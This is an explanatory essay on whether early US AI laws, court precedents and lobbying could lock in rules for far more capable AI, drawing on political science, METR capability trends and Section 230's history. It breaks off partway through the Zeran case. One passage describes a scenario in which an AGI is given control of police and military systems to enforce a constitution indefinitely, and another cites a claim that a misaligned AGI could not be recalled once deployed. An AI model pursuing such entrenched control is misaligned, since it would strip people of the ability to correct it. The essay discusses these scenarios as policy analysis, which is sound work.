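# Could early laws, court rulings and lobbying fix the rules for more capable AI?

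## The argument that early AI rules could become fixed

Legislatures, courts and companies are making the first rules written for artificial intelligence. In the United States, states have passed laws on AI-generated imagery and safety disclosures, members of Congress have introduced bills that would override some state law, and people have sued over training data and harm to users. Almost all of these laws, bills and lawsuits respond to systems that exist today. Some lawyers, researchers and campaigners fear that a few of the resulting rules will still stand when AI is far more capable, and that changing them will by then be very difficult or politically impossible. This is usually called lock-in, where a rule stays in force even if most people would now choose another. Lock-in is an extreme case of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, so that an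 early choice narrows later ones.

The fear is directly relevant to iterative deployment, a popular plan for introducing AI safely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out the plan in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) The company would release a series of gradually stronger systems, so that people and institutions could see what went wrong and "put regulation in place" while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves in a continuous series of steps, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In *Ten years*, an anniversary post, OpenAI called the strategy one of its best decisions and said it had become the industry standard.

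Iterative deployment requires correcting laws as well as models. Engineers can patch a model after a failure, but society learns from the failure only if somebody also changes the rule that allowed it. Neither of OpenAI's two policy statements explains how a legislature or a court would do so. If the first rules cannot be corrected, people will still notice small early failures, but the next, stronger system will arrive under the same law.

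### Who makes AI rules in the United States

No single body makes the rules for AI in the United States. Congress passes federal laws, called statutes. Both chambers must pass a bill and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override the president's veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority hold up a vote. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, estimated that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators' votes to pass an ordinary bill restricting state AI laws. Each state has its own legislature, governor and courts, and states have traditionally regulated health, safety and consumer protection. Agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration write detailed regulations under powers that statutes give them.

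| Maker | Form of rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Federal statute | Congress, by a new statute; courts, if the statute breaches the Constitution |
| Federal agency | Regulation | The agency; Congress; courts, if the agency exceeded its powers |
| State legislature | State statute | The same state; Congress, by overriding it; courts |
| Court | Precedent | A higher court, or the same court later; the legislature, if the ruling interprets a statute |
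| Parties to a lawsuit | Settlement | The parties |

A precedent is a court decision that later courts must or usually do follow. Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The federal rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Congress can preempt state law expressly, and courts can also infer preemption where federal regulation is so pervasive that it fills a whole field. An immunity bars a class of claims against a defendant, even if the defendant was careless or at fault. The best-known example in technology law is Section 230, the 1996 statute under which websites do not count as the publisher of what others post. A settlement ends a lawsuit by agreement, without a final ruling, so it creates no precedent, though other companies may well study its terms.

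### Five premises

Stated step by step, the argument runs:

1. Governments and courts are making rules now, for present AI systems.
2. Some of those rules will resist change.
3. Much more capable systems will arrive while the rules still stand.
4. The rules will fit those systems badly.
5. Later reform will not undo the resulting harm.

All five have to be true of the same rule. For example, a state ban on AI-generated sexual images of children may last for a century without troubling anyone.

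There is little dispute about premise 1. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a New York University count of 107 AI laws that forty-one states passed in 2024. Most were narrow, and sixteen states merely set up bodies to study the subject. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would impose federal duties on such risks and bar state laws aimed at model development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft by September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The court cases on copyright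 and on liability for harm are also evidence for this premise.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Winter and Bullock (2026) claim in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", but they assert this in passing and do not measure it. As a current example, Londono (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the Congress elected in November 2026 want tougher AI law, but any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers a light touch. One president's veto would delay a law by only a few years, which falls short of lock-in. Better evidence comes from the thirty-year record of Section 230, the early rules for other technologies, and the strength of the coalitions now lobbying over AI.

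How long a rule must last to satisfy premise 3 depends on how fast AI advances. In late 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimated that the cost of a given level of AI capability was falling roughly fortyfold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 64,000 in three years, which is a short life for a statute. OpenAI also expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026, but progress far exceeded that forecast, most visibly in mathematics. So the argument does not need a rule that lasts a generation, and an ordinary period of congressional inaction may be enough. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, noted that by March 2026 Congress had gone nearly eight years without amending Section 230.

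Premise 4 needs its own support because an old rule may still fit. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises a similar worry about a whole regulatory approach. Regulators could focus on a few big companies because better AI came from enormous training runs, and that approach weakens if better AI starts to come from somewhere else. Both examples concern rules tied to a technical measurement. A duty to take reasonable care doesn't depend on how developers build a model, so it should remain suitable for much longer. Evidence for or against the premise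 would therefore come from how lawmakers draft thresholds and delegate the power to update them, and from how well courts can apply general doctrines to AI.

The claim that the mistake would be permanent rests on premise 5. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a strong version of this premise, that nobody could recall, patch or contain a misaligned AGI (one whose behaviour departs from what people intend or value) with strategic capabilities once it was deployed. The history of legislation can't test that claim, because it concerns what AI systems would do rather than how legislatures behave. Early choices could also have lasting effects in a milder way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls early technical and governance choices that leave durable traces in later models "foundational imprints", and points to Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive requests in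 line with China's content rules. Repealing such a rule would not retrain the models. Someone who rejects premise 5 is left with the weaker but still significant conclusion that people may spend years under a bad rule that most of them want gone.

### Carson's "meta-law"

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 18 March 2026, held for the thirtieth anniversary of Section 230, Brad Carson made this argument while urging Congress not to preempt state AI laws without a federal framework to replace them. Carson is a former congressman from Oklahoma who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) called Section 230 a "meta-law", meaning "a law that determines who will govern an emerging industry" rather than how. He argued that the first meta-law "often becomes the last major law" because it decides who will have the power to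 resist later corrections.

According to Carson, this happened in two ways. The immunity was so broad that courts never worked out, case by case, what platforms owe to the people they harm. The federal statute also overrode state law, so states could not test alternatives. Only Congress could act, and it could not reach a consensus. Carson warned that a federal ban on state AI laws with nothing in their place would have both effects again, and faster. It would stop states from applying their own liability and consumer law, and it would shut injured people out of court before any federal alternative existed.

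The idea of a meta-law narrows the search for dangerous rules. Whoever set a safety standard can raise it if it proves too weak, but if a law has removed the body that would have done so, the correction has to come from elsewhere. Few of the 107 state laws of 2024 are meta-laws, while a broad preemption statute clearly is one.

But "often" rests on a single case in the testimony, and Section 230 is an imperfect example because it settled an outcome (many claims fail) as well as a question of authority. Broader histories support the opposite view. Bullock examined electricity and aviation in some detail, and also cites railroads, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet. Bullock found that in every case, states and the federal government worked out their shares of authority through repeated adjustment as the technology changed. Fu and Phillips-Robins reach much the same conclusion.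 On this evidence, the first law about who governs has usually been revised. However, much of this history comes from a time when Congress was less polarised, and Bullock grants that piecemeal revision may be harder now than in the twentieth century.

### Three kinds of lasting rule

Daphne Keller, another witness at the March hearing, gave a different explanation for why Section 230 has lasted. Keller, who directs work on platform regulation at Stanford and was once a lawyer at Google, conceded that the statute is "not even well written", but thinks it struck a balance that has served its purpose and that none of the alternatives so far would be better. If Keller is right, Section 230 has lasted because it works, and its age is not a reason to worry.

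Carson's explanation is that people would choose another rule but cannot get it passed. This is lock-in in the strict sense, and it is hard to distinguish from Keller's case by looking at the statutes, because in both cases the law stays the same. One test is whether a particular replacement has broad support and still fails. The answer can be unclear, as Lima-Strong's transcript shows. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, wanted reform that would make platforms suppress less lawful speech, but he now feared that full repeal, which he had once called for, would bring more censorship. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, wanted stronger protection for users, especially children. Nearly everyone was dissatisfied, but there was little sign of agreement on a replacement. Schatz also pointed out that Section 230 is an ordinary federal statute, which Congress can rewrite whenever it has the votes.

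A rule that nobody could reverse, even with enough votes, would differ from one that is merely hard to change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how such a rule might arise. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, gives that AGI control over police and military systems, stores copies in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that its successors have not drifted. Such a constitution could operate indefinitely. Nothing in present AI law resembles this. Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for cases of this kind, while writers on regulation mostly use it for blocked reform, so people who read both can mistake a law that is hard to change for a permanent one.

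The irreversible harm in Premise 5 could happen even if the rule that allowed it is later reversed. For example, a statute could permit a catastrophe in its fifth year even if Congress repeals the statute the following year.

### Too lax or too strict

Carson fears that a lax rule will become fixed. So does the law professor Zephyr Teachout, who complained in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies were asking for preemption of state laws, a regulator of their own and immunity from laws against collusion. Others fear that early rules will be too strict. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that prescriptive mandates for a new technology risk "freezing early assumptions into law" and limiting experimentation. Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power as a cautionary example. They argue that regulation made it too expensive to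 compete, and that air pollution it could have prevented has probably shortened hundreds of thousands of lives.

People who agree that early AI rules could become fixed can still want contradictory policies. Bullock opposes a sweeping ban on state AI laws, but accepts that premature state regulation could become hard to change and that this strengthens the case for preempting it early. Carson, however, expects early preemption itself to become hard to change.

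A single rule can also be too strict in some ways and too lax in others. A law that covers only models above a set training cost will miss dangerous models that become cheap to train. If the threshold is an amount of computation instead, the law will cover more and more models that nobody considers advanced as computing gets cheaper. A ban on state AI laws restricts what states can do and leaves developers with fewer rules to follow.

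In response, Winter and Bullock propose writing few restrictive rules now and spending heavily on the government's ability to write good ones later, through reporting duties, whistleblower protections and expert staff. Bullock (2026) concedes that this will not satisfy everyone. A libertarian may worry that a government equipped to regulate will find reasons to do so, while someone confident that strict rules would do more good than harm will think the proposal does not go far enough. Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only once the dangers are unmistakable will probably start too late.

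## Why laws and rulings are hard to change once made

Legal systems deliberately make laws somewhat hard to change. Aristotle thought that changing laws lightly weakened people's respect for them, and people who build a factory or sign a long contract want some assurance that the next legislature won't change the terms. The second premise of the lock-in argument goes further, because it requires rules to stay in force after most people have stopped wanting them. Political scientists and legal scholars have proposed several causes of this persistence, and a few have measured how long laws last.

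### Legislative deadlock

The most obvious reason laws are hard to change is that many people can block a bill. The US system has many veto players, which are people or bodies that must agree before a law can change. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel worked out which members of Congress decide whether a law can move, and found that it usually isn't the member in the ideological middle.

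Imagine the 100 senators lined up by how strictly they want to regulate AI. Senator 1 is the most lenient and senator 100 the strictest, and the president is lenient too. If someone proposes a stricter law, the president will veto it, so its supporters need 67 votes to override the veto. The 67 strictest senators are numbers 34 to 100, so the bill succeeds only if senator 34 prefers it to the existing law. If someone proposes a looser law, the president will sign it, but its supporters still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The 60 most lenient senators are numbers 1 to 60, so this bill succeeds only if senator 60 prefers it to the existing law.

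If the existing law falls between what senators 34 and 60 want, it stays where it is, because senator 34 won't vote to make it stricter and senator 60 won't vote to make it looser. Krehbiel called this range the gridlock interval. A law that exactly suits senator 35 would be an example of lock-in in the strict sense, because it would survive even though 65 of the 100 senators want a stricter one.

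Electing a different president helps change the law less than one might expect. Suppose the 100 senators are ranked from the one who wants the loosest law to the one who wants the strictest. Under a strict president, a stricter law needs only the 60 votes that end a filibuster, so it depends on the support of senator 41. A looser law now needs the 67 votes that override a veto, so it depends on the support of senator 67.

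| President | Senator who decides on a stricter law | Senator who decides on a looser law | Laws that cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 34 | 60 | Between 34 and 60 |
| Strict | 41 | 67 | Between 41 and 67 |

Laws between the positions of senators 34 and 41 can now become stricter, but anything between 41 and 60 is stuck under both presidents.

The model also predicts how far Congress will move a law when it can change it. Suppose each senator's number is also a position on a scale, and the president is the lenient one described earlier. If the law is at 20, it is 14 steps from senator 34, who will accept any bill up to 14 steps away on the other side, which is 48. If the law is at 30, senator 34 will accept nothing stricter than 38. Congress can therefore change a very bad law a lot but a moderately bad one only a little, and the new law then stays in place because it is inside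 the interval.

This complicates iterative deployment, which relies on small early failures to prompt better rules. Suppose the law is at 45, and a run of minor AI accidents makes every senator want rules five steps stricter. Senator 34 now wants a law at 39, which is still more lenient than the current law, so the law stays where it is. A scare that moved every senator by 20 steps would put senator 34 at 54, and Congress could then tighten the law. An accident will therefore not change the law unless it persuades the senators who were least worried before, as well as those who already wanted stricter rules.

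Krehbiel's model leaves out a lot. A bill can also fail in the House, and party leaders and committee chairs can block a vote on it in either chamber. But members can attach a provision to a must-pass spending or defence bill, and some budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. The model also assumes that everyone disagrees along a single line from lenient to strict, which doesn't fit the two parties' partly opposite complaints about Section 230.

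### Policy feedback and increasing returns

Krehbiel takes senators' views as given, but a law can change those views or change who puts pressure on them. In this process, called policy feedback, a law alters who has the money, organisation and motive to defend or attack it. Haselswerdt (2014) remarks in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* that the politics of a law in many ways begins only after it has passed.

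The political scientist Paul Pierson set out the standard version of this idea in a 1993 article, *When Effect Becomes Cause*. He distinguished the resources a policy provides from the ideas and information it gives people about their interests. A pension programme does both. It pays retired people, who then have something to lose, and leads everyone else to plan their old age around the payments. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2005 to move part of Social Security, the US public pension, into private accounts, neither chamber of Congress voted on the plan, although his party controlled both.

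In 2000 Pierson connected this to increasing returns, the idea from economics that each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive. The economist W. Brian Arthur had identified four conditions that produce this effect when technologies compete, and Pierson argued that politics often meets them too. All four could plausibly apply to an AI rule. Companies pay large set-up costs to comply with it. Their lawyers and engineers get better at working under it. Insurers, customers and suppliers write contracts that assume it, so any one of them would lose by departing from it alone. And once people expect the rule to last, they invest accordingly, which makes it more likely to last.

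Pierson used an urn to show why early steps matter most. The urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is two in three. Once the urn contains a hundred balls, adding one more shifts the proportions by less than a percentage point. The proportions eventually settle, but nobody can predict where, because every outcome from almost all black to almost all red is equally likely. This is a simple example of path dependence, and it shows that the arrangement that survives need not have been the best one available.

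Legislatures can undo earlier decisions, which the urn model doesn't allow. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, gives benefits to millions of people, yet Scheffler (2024) points out that Congress or the courts have repealed or cut back several of its most consequential provisions. The Supreme Court made the expansion of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, optional for states in 2012. Congress repealed a long-term care insurance scheme in 2013 and a tax on expensive employer health plans in 2019, before either took effect. Scheffler attributes such losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which the compromises that help a law to pass leave it less secure afterwards.

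When the long-term care scheme was repealed, nobody had yet received a benefit from it, so it had few defenders. The companies and unions that expected to pay the health-plan tax had nine years to fight it. A duty on AI developers that begins several years after enactment would be vulnerable in the same way, whereas an immunity from lawsuits usually helps its beneficiaries from the first day. This suggests that feedback will tend to protect lax rules better than strict ones. But a strict licensing rule can gain defenders quickly if it creates paid work for auditors or keeps new competitors away from companies that already hold licences.

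### Concentrated benefits and scattered costs

Even without any feedback over time, the people who gain from a rule may be better organised than the people who pay for it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that each year a rule costs 100 million people $3 each and gives three companies $100 million each, so its total costs and benefits are equal. Each company could sensibly spend millions of dollars a year to keep the rule, but few people would give up an afternoon to save $3. Even those who cared would have reason to let others do the campaigning, because they would save the $3 whether or not they helped. According to an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, most voters are also too busy with their own lives to follow closely what the federal government does, so a legislator may face no consequences for siding with the companies.

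Small, wealthy groups get their way less often than Olson's argument predicts. In 1986 Congress abolished many tax breaks that well-funded lobbies had defended, in exchange for lower tax rates. It brought a number of them back over the following decades, which fits Olson's argument better. In AI, the scattered public is seldom a company's only opponent. Some opponents, such as publishers and record labels, are also few and well organised.

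The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues tested this more systematically in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They sampled 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002, interviewed about 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for about four years. On roughly 60% of the issues, policy did not change. When it did, it usually changed substantially. The side with more money did not reliably win, and resources explained only a small part of the outcomes.

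Money may still matter a good deal. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, which wealthy groups may have won. Groups that are content with a rule need only prevent change, which is easier than achieving it. The study also can't show whether the other 40% of issues moved towards what the public wanted, and four years is short compared with the life of most laws. But it does support the prediction that, in AI policy, whoever is happy with the rule in force starts with a considerable advantage, whether that rule is lax or strict.

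### Precedent

Precedent gives courts a reason to leave rules alone, even though they can change them without 60 Senate votes or a president's signature. In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued that following precedent makes legal doctrine depend on the order in which cases reach the courts.

For example, suppose the first lawsuit over a new kind of software involves a careful company and a trivial loss. The court finds for the company and rules broadly that makers of such software owe their users no duty. A second lawsuit involves a reckless company and a serious injury, but the judge must either apply the earlier rule or find a relevant difference between the two cases. If the second lawsuit had come first, the general rule might well have been that a duty exists, with an exception for trivial losses, even with the same facts and judges. A company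 that faces many lawsuits can influence which cases are decided first by settling those it is likely to lose and fighting those it is likely to win.

US courts are especially reluctant to overrule a precedent that interprets a statute, because they reason that Congress can correct any mistake. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), Marvel had agreed to pay royalties with no end date for a Spider-Man toy that Stephen Kimble had patented. Under a 1964 precedent, nobody can collect patent royalties for use after the patent has expired. Economists had criticised that rule for decades, but six of the nine Supreme Court justices kept it and advised critics to take their objections to Congress, which had passed up several chances to change it.

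The Court's reasoning makes sense if Congress can act. But if the statute is inside the gridlock interval, Congress cannot make the correction the Court is waiting for, and two moderate obstacles add up to a severe one. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (Merrill 2018) examines the opposite response. When judges see that lawmakers cannot amend a text, because the procedure is difficult or because nobody has managed it for a long time, they may start to update it themselves by reading it differently. Merrill thinks this is a poor substitute for amendment because voters have no say in it, some texts are too precise to reinterpret, and judges may have institutional reasons to leave a bad policy alone. Merrill would rather reformers pursue new legislation and regulation, which later lawmakers can amend more easily.

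Courts do overturn precedents, but it can take decades. In 1911 the Supreme Court made it automatically illegal for a manufacturer to set the minimum price at which shops could resell its goods, and it did not overrule that decision until 2007, 96 years later. State courts are a quicker way to change state law, because fifty court systems can reach different answers and compare the results, as long as no federal rule overrides them all.

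### How long laws last

These explanations are all plausible and easy to illustrate with examples, but a few laws that were hard to change are weak evidence about laws in general. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that people believe government programmes are immortal because they look at survivors such as Social Security and don't see the ones that ended. To avoid this problem, a researcher has to start with a full set of laws or proposals and follow all of them, including the forgotten ones.

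The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies put to referendums in the United States since 1900, all with votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. The weather or a local scandal could have decided votes that close, so the policies that barely passed should otherwise resemble the ones that barely failed. Any later difference between the two groups is then probably an effect of the vote itself. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually became law did so within the first few decades.

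The best evidence that an early choice can have very long-lasting effects comes from close votes, and it suggests that policies are harder to change than many would have guessed. If two states with almost identical electorates voted 50.5% and 49.5% for the same policy, the state that passed it would still be about 40 percentage points more likely to have it a hundred years later.

The explanation that best fits Freitas-Groff's data is that people stop paying attention, which challenges the theory of policy feedback. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, interest then falls back to normal, and the result stands because few people are thinking about it. Freitas-Groff found no sign that people changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies built up support over time. Consistent with the attention explanation, policies that had more news coverage or directly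 affected more people were somewhat less durable.

If that is right, the AI rules most likely to last are the obscure ones. A ban on a famous product will get attention for as long as people argue about the product, but the same law's definition of "developer", or a clause that displaces state law on some narrow point, may get none. The attention AI now gets is a reason to expect more revision than Freitas-Groff found for the average referendum, though attention had a modest effect in the data.

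Another reason for caution is that Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was, so a heavily amended law could still count as a survivor. The method also applies most directly to close votes. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff estimated that the effect after a century would be about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because popular proposals that fail tend to pass later. The smaller sample from Congress showed a similar overall pattern, but failed proposals there often passed later in a weaker form. Campaigners also try again after a near miss. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same design on local votes about preserving land. They found that towns where a measure barely failed later held an average of about 0.5 more referendums than towns where one barely passed.

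Studies of federal law find much more change, partly because they count smaller changes. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked the spending of every federal domestic programme Congress created between 1971 and 2003. It found that Congress regularly restructured, resized and ended programmes, and was more likely to do so when its partisan make-up had shifted from that of the Congress that created them. By Patashnik's account of the study, a programme has a 4–5% chance of changing form or ending in each of its first ten years, when the risk is highest.

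Those programmes all have budgets that Congress must revisit, so they are probably easier to change than an immunity or a liability rule. An immunity doesn't need to be renewed each year, and it has no funding for opponents to cut. The study also counts ended and transformed programmes together, so the 4–5% includes programmes that continued under another name.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why later Congresses amend some significant laws, on any subject, soon after passage and leave others untouched. They argue that whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency at enactment, and how far the House and Senate disagreed, have a lasting influence. Two laws on the same subject could therefore differ in how soon they are amended because of who was in office when each passed. But an amendment may strengthen or weaken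 a law, and even a law amended many times may keep the provision that most needed changing.

If just under 80% of narrowly successful policies are still in force after a century, they disappear at an average rate of a little over 0.2% a year. That is about a twentieth of the yearly rate at which young federal programmes change or end. The two figures come from different kinds of policy, but the gap is probably mainly because adjusting a rule is much easier than getting rid of it. Replacing a future AI law whose whole approach is wrong is therefore likely to take much longer than changing one that needs only adjustment.

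### Legal and technical speed

Whether any of these rates is too slow depends on what happens to AI in the meantime. Suppose Congress has a 5% chance of amending a particular law each year, close to the figure for young programmes. The chance that the law is still unamended after *t* years is then 0.95 to the power *t*, which falls to one half at about 13.5 years, the median time to a first amendment.

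One measure of AI progress to compare with this is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then estimates the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled newcomer to the project two hours, though the model will usually finish much sooner.

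Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, there would be ten doublings in three years and 45 in 13.5 years. Slower rates give fewer, but still a lot:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 3 years | Doublings in 13.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10 | 45 |
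| 131 days (METR, trend since 2023) | 8 | 38 |
| 197 days (METR, whole period since 2019) | 6 | 25 |
| 18 months (hypothetical) | 2 | 9 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Ten doublings would give a horizon of about 14 years of full-time work, which is hard to picture but not absurd. Forty-five doublings would give more than 400 billion years of work, but no such task exists, and the measure would have become meaningless well before then.

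The trend may also change much sooner. The second and third rates in the table, from a January update by METR (2026), show that progress has already sped up once. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that it may be speeding up again at one company, perhaps because AI is helping with the research, although METR was unsure of the cause. Progress could also slow if computing power or useful training data became scarce.

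Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human times changed it by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be about 2.3 times longer or shorter, but at the current pace that is only four or five months of progress.

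A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, although the newest models had improved in a year from clearly below the required standard to around it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. If real work trails the benchmarks by a constant factor, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months, which makes little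 difference over the life of a law. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that the true doubling time is also longer.

The legal half of the comparison is just as rough. A constant 5% rate is too simple, since the rate falls as programmes age. If it fell to 2.5% after the first ten years, the median would rise from 13.5 years to about 17. Amendments also don't arrive at random. Baumgartner and colleagues found long periods without change followed by large changes, and a sufficiently bad event can produce a law in days. Within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised military force against those responsible, with only one vote against across both chambers. In Krehbiel's terms, the attacks had shifted the positions of nearly all legislators, including the pivotal senator 34.

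A disaster could let Congress catch up with AI very quickly, but a law written in a hurry can become hard to change. The 2001 authorisation for the use of military force was about sixty words long and had no expiry date. More than a decade later, presidents were relying on it to fight the Islamic State, a group that did not exist in that form when Congress voted.

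## How Section 230 became settled law for the internet

The central sentence of Section 230 is only 26 words long. Few people noticed it when Congress passed it in February 1996, and it was unclear how much protection it gave. Judges broadened much of that protection through their rulings over the next two decades, while companies that did not exist in 1996 built businesses that relied on it.

### Two lawsuits over message boards

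Before 1996, American defamation law treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that printed a false and damaging statement was responsible for it as if it had made the statement itself. A bookshop or newsstand was responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the statement said.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial court in New York had to decide which rule applied to an online service. CompuServe carried an electronic newsletter called Rumorville, and one of the newsletter's competitors sued over it. Because CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it went online, the judge compared the company to a "public library, book store, or newsstand" (quoted by the Digital Media Law Project) and ruled that it was not liable for statements it had no reason to know about.

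Prodigy, a rival with at least two million subscribers, advertised itself as a family service. It used software to screen posts for offensive language and had "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy pointed out that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to check in advance. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Ain (1995) held that Prodigy was a publisher anyway, because it had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control".

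After these two rulings, a company that deleted some offensive posts risked liability for every post it missed, and would have been safer deleting nothing. The Cato Institute, which supports Section 230, calls this the "moderator's dilemma". Ain thought the worry was exaggerated, because customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra risk.

No appeals court ever reviewed Ain's ruling. In October 1995 Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). The ruling came from a single state trial court, bound no other court and might not have lasted. But the House of Representatives had already voted in August to reverse it, and Congress went on to write a permanent national rule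 in response.

### What Congress wrote

Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed Section 230 in the House as an alternative to a Senate bill that would make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Negotiators from the two chambers put both proposals into the Communications Decency Act. The Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions in 1997, but Section 230 survived because nobody had challenged it.

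In *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary*, Goldman (2026), a law professor who supports the statute, credits America Online (AOL) with a key role in creating Section 230 and sees traces of AOL's peculiar jargon in its terms. Goldman also points out that Google and Facebook did not exist yet, so "Big Tech" did not lobby for it. Most internet executives were too worried about going to prison under the indecency provisions to celebrate, and they were unsure what Section 230 meant.

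Section 230, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, contains two protections in subsection (c). Under (c)(1), nobody may treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is almost anything that connects several users to a server, including a social network or a library's computers. An information content provider is whoever is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but can't treat the website as the review's publisher. The website has no protection under (c)(1) if its own staff wrote the review.

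Paragraph (c)(2) protects services from liability for action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Paragraph (c)(1) has no good-faith requirement, which is one reason companies often prefer to rely on it, even in disputes over removed posts.

Congress also excluded some areas of law from the immunity, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. But it barred any state-law claim that is "inconsistent with this section". That clause prevents states from imposing liability that Section 230 rules out, which is why Carson complained that states could not test alternatives.

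The negotiators stated in their official report that one purpose of Section 230 was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. Rozenshtein (2023) observes in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* that Congress could have done that by forbidding courts to treat a service as a publisher because it moderates content. The sentence Congress passed has no such limit, so it must do more than overrule one case. Lawyers have argued ever since about how much more it does.

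### *Zeran v. America Online*

A federal appeals court answered that question for the first time in November 1997. On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used an AOL message board to advertise T-shirts with offensive jokes about the attack. The post told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle businessman who had nothing to do with it. Zeran called AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing. By 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran sued AOL the following April, and the court applied Section 230 even though the posts were older than the statute.

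Zeran accepted that AOL was not liable as a publisher, but argued that it could be liable as a distributor. He pointed out that Congress had mentioned only publishers, and that AOL knew about the posts because he had told it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this argument for two reasons.

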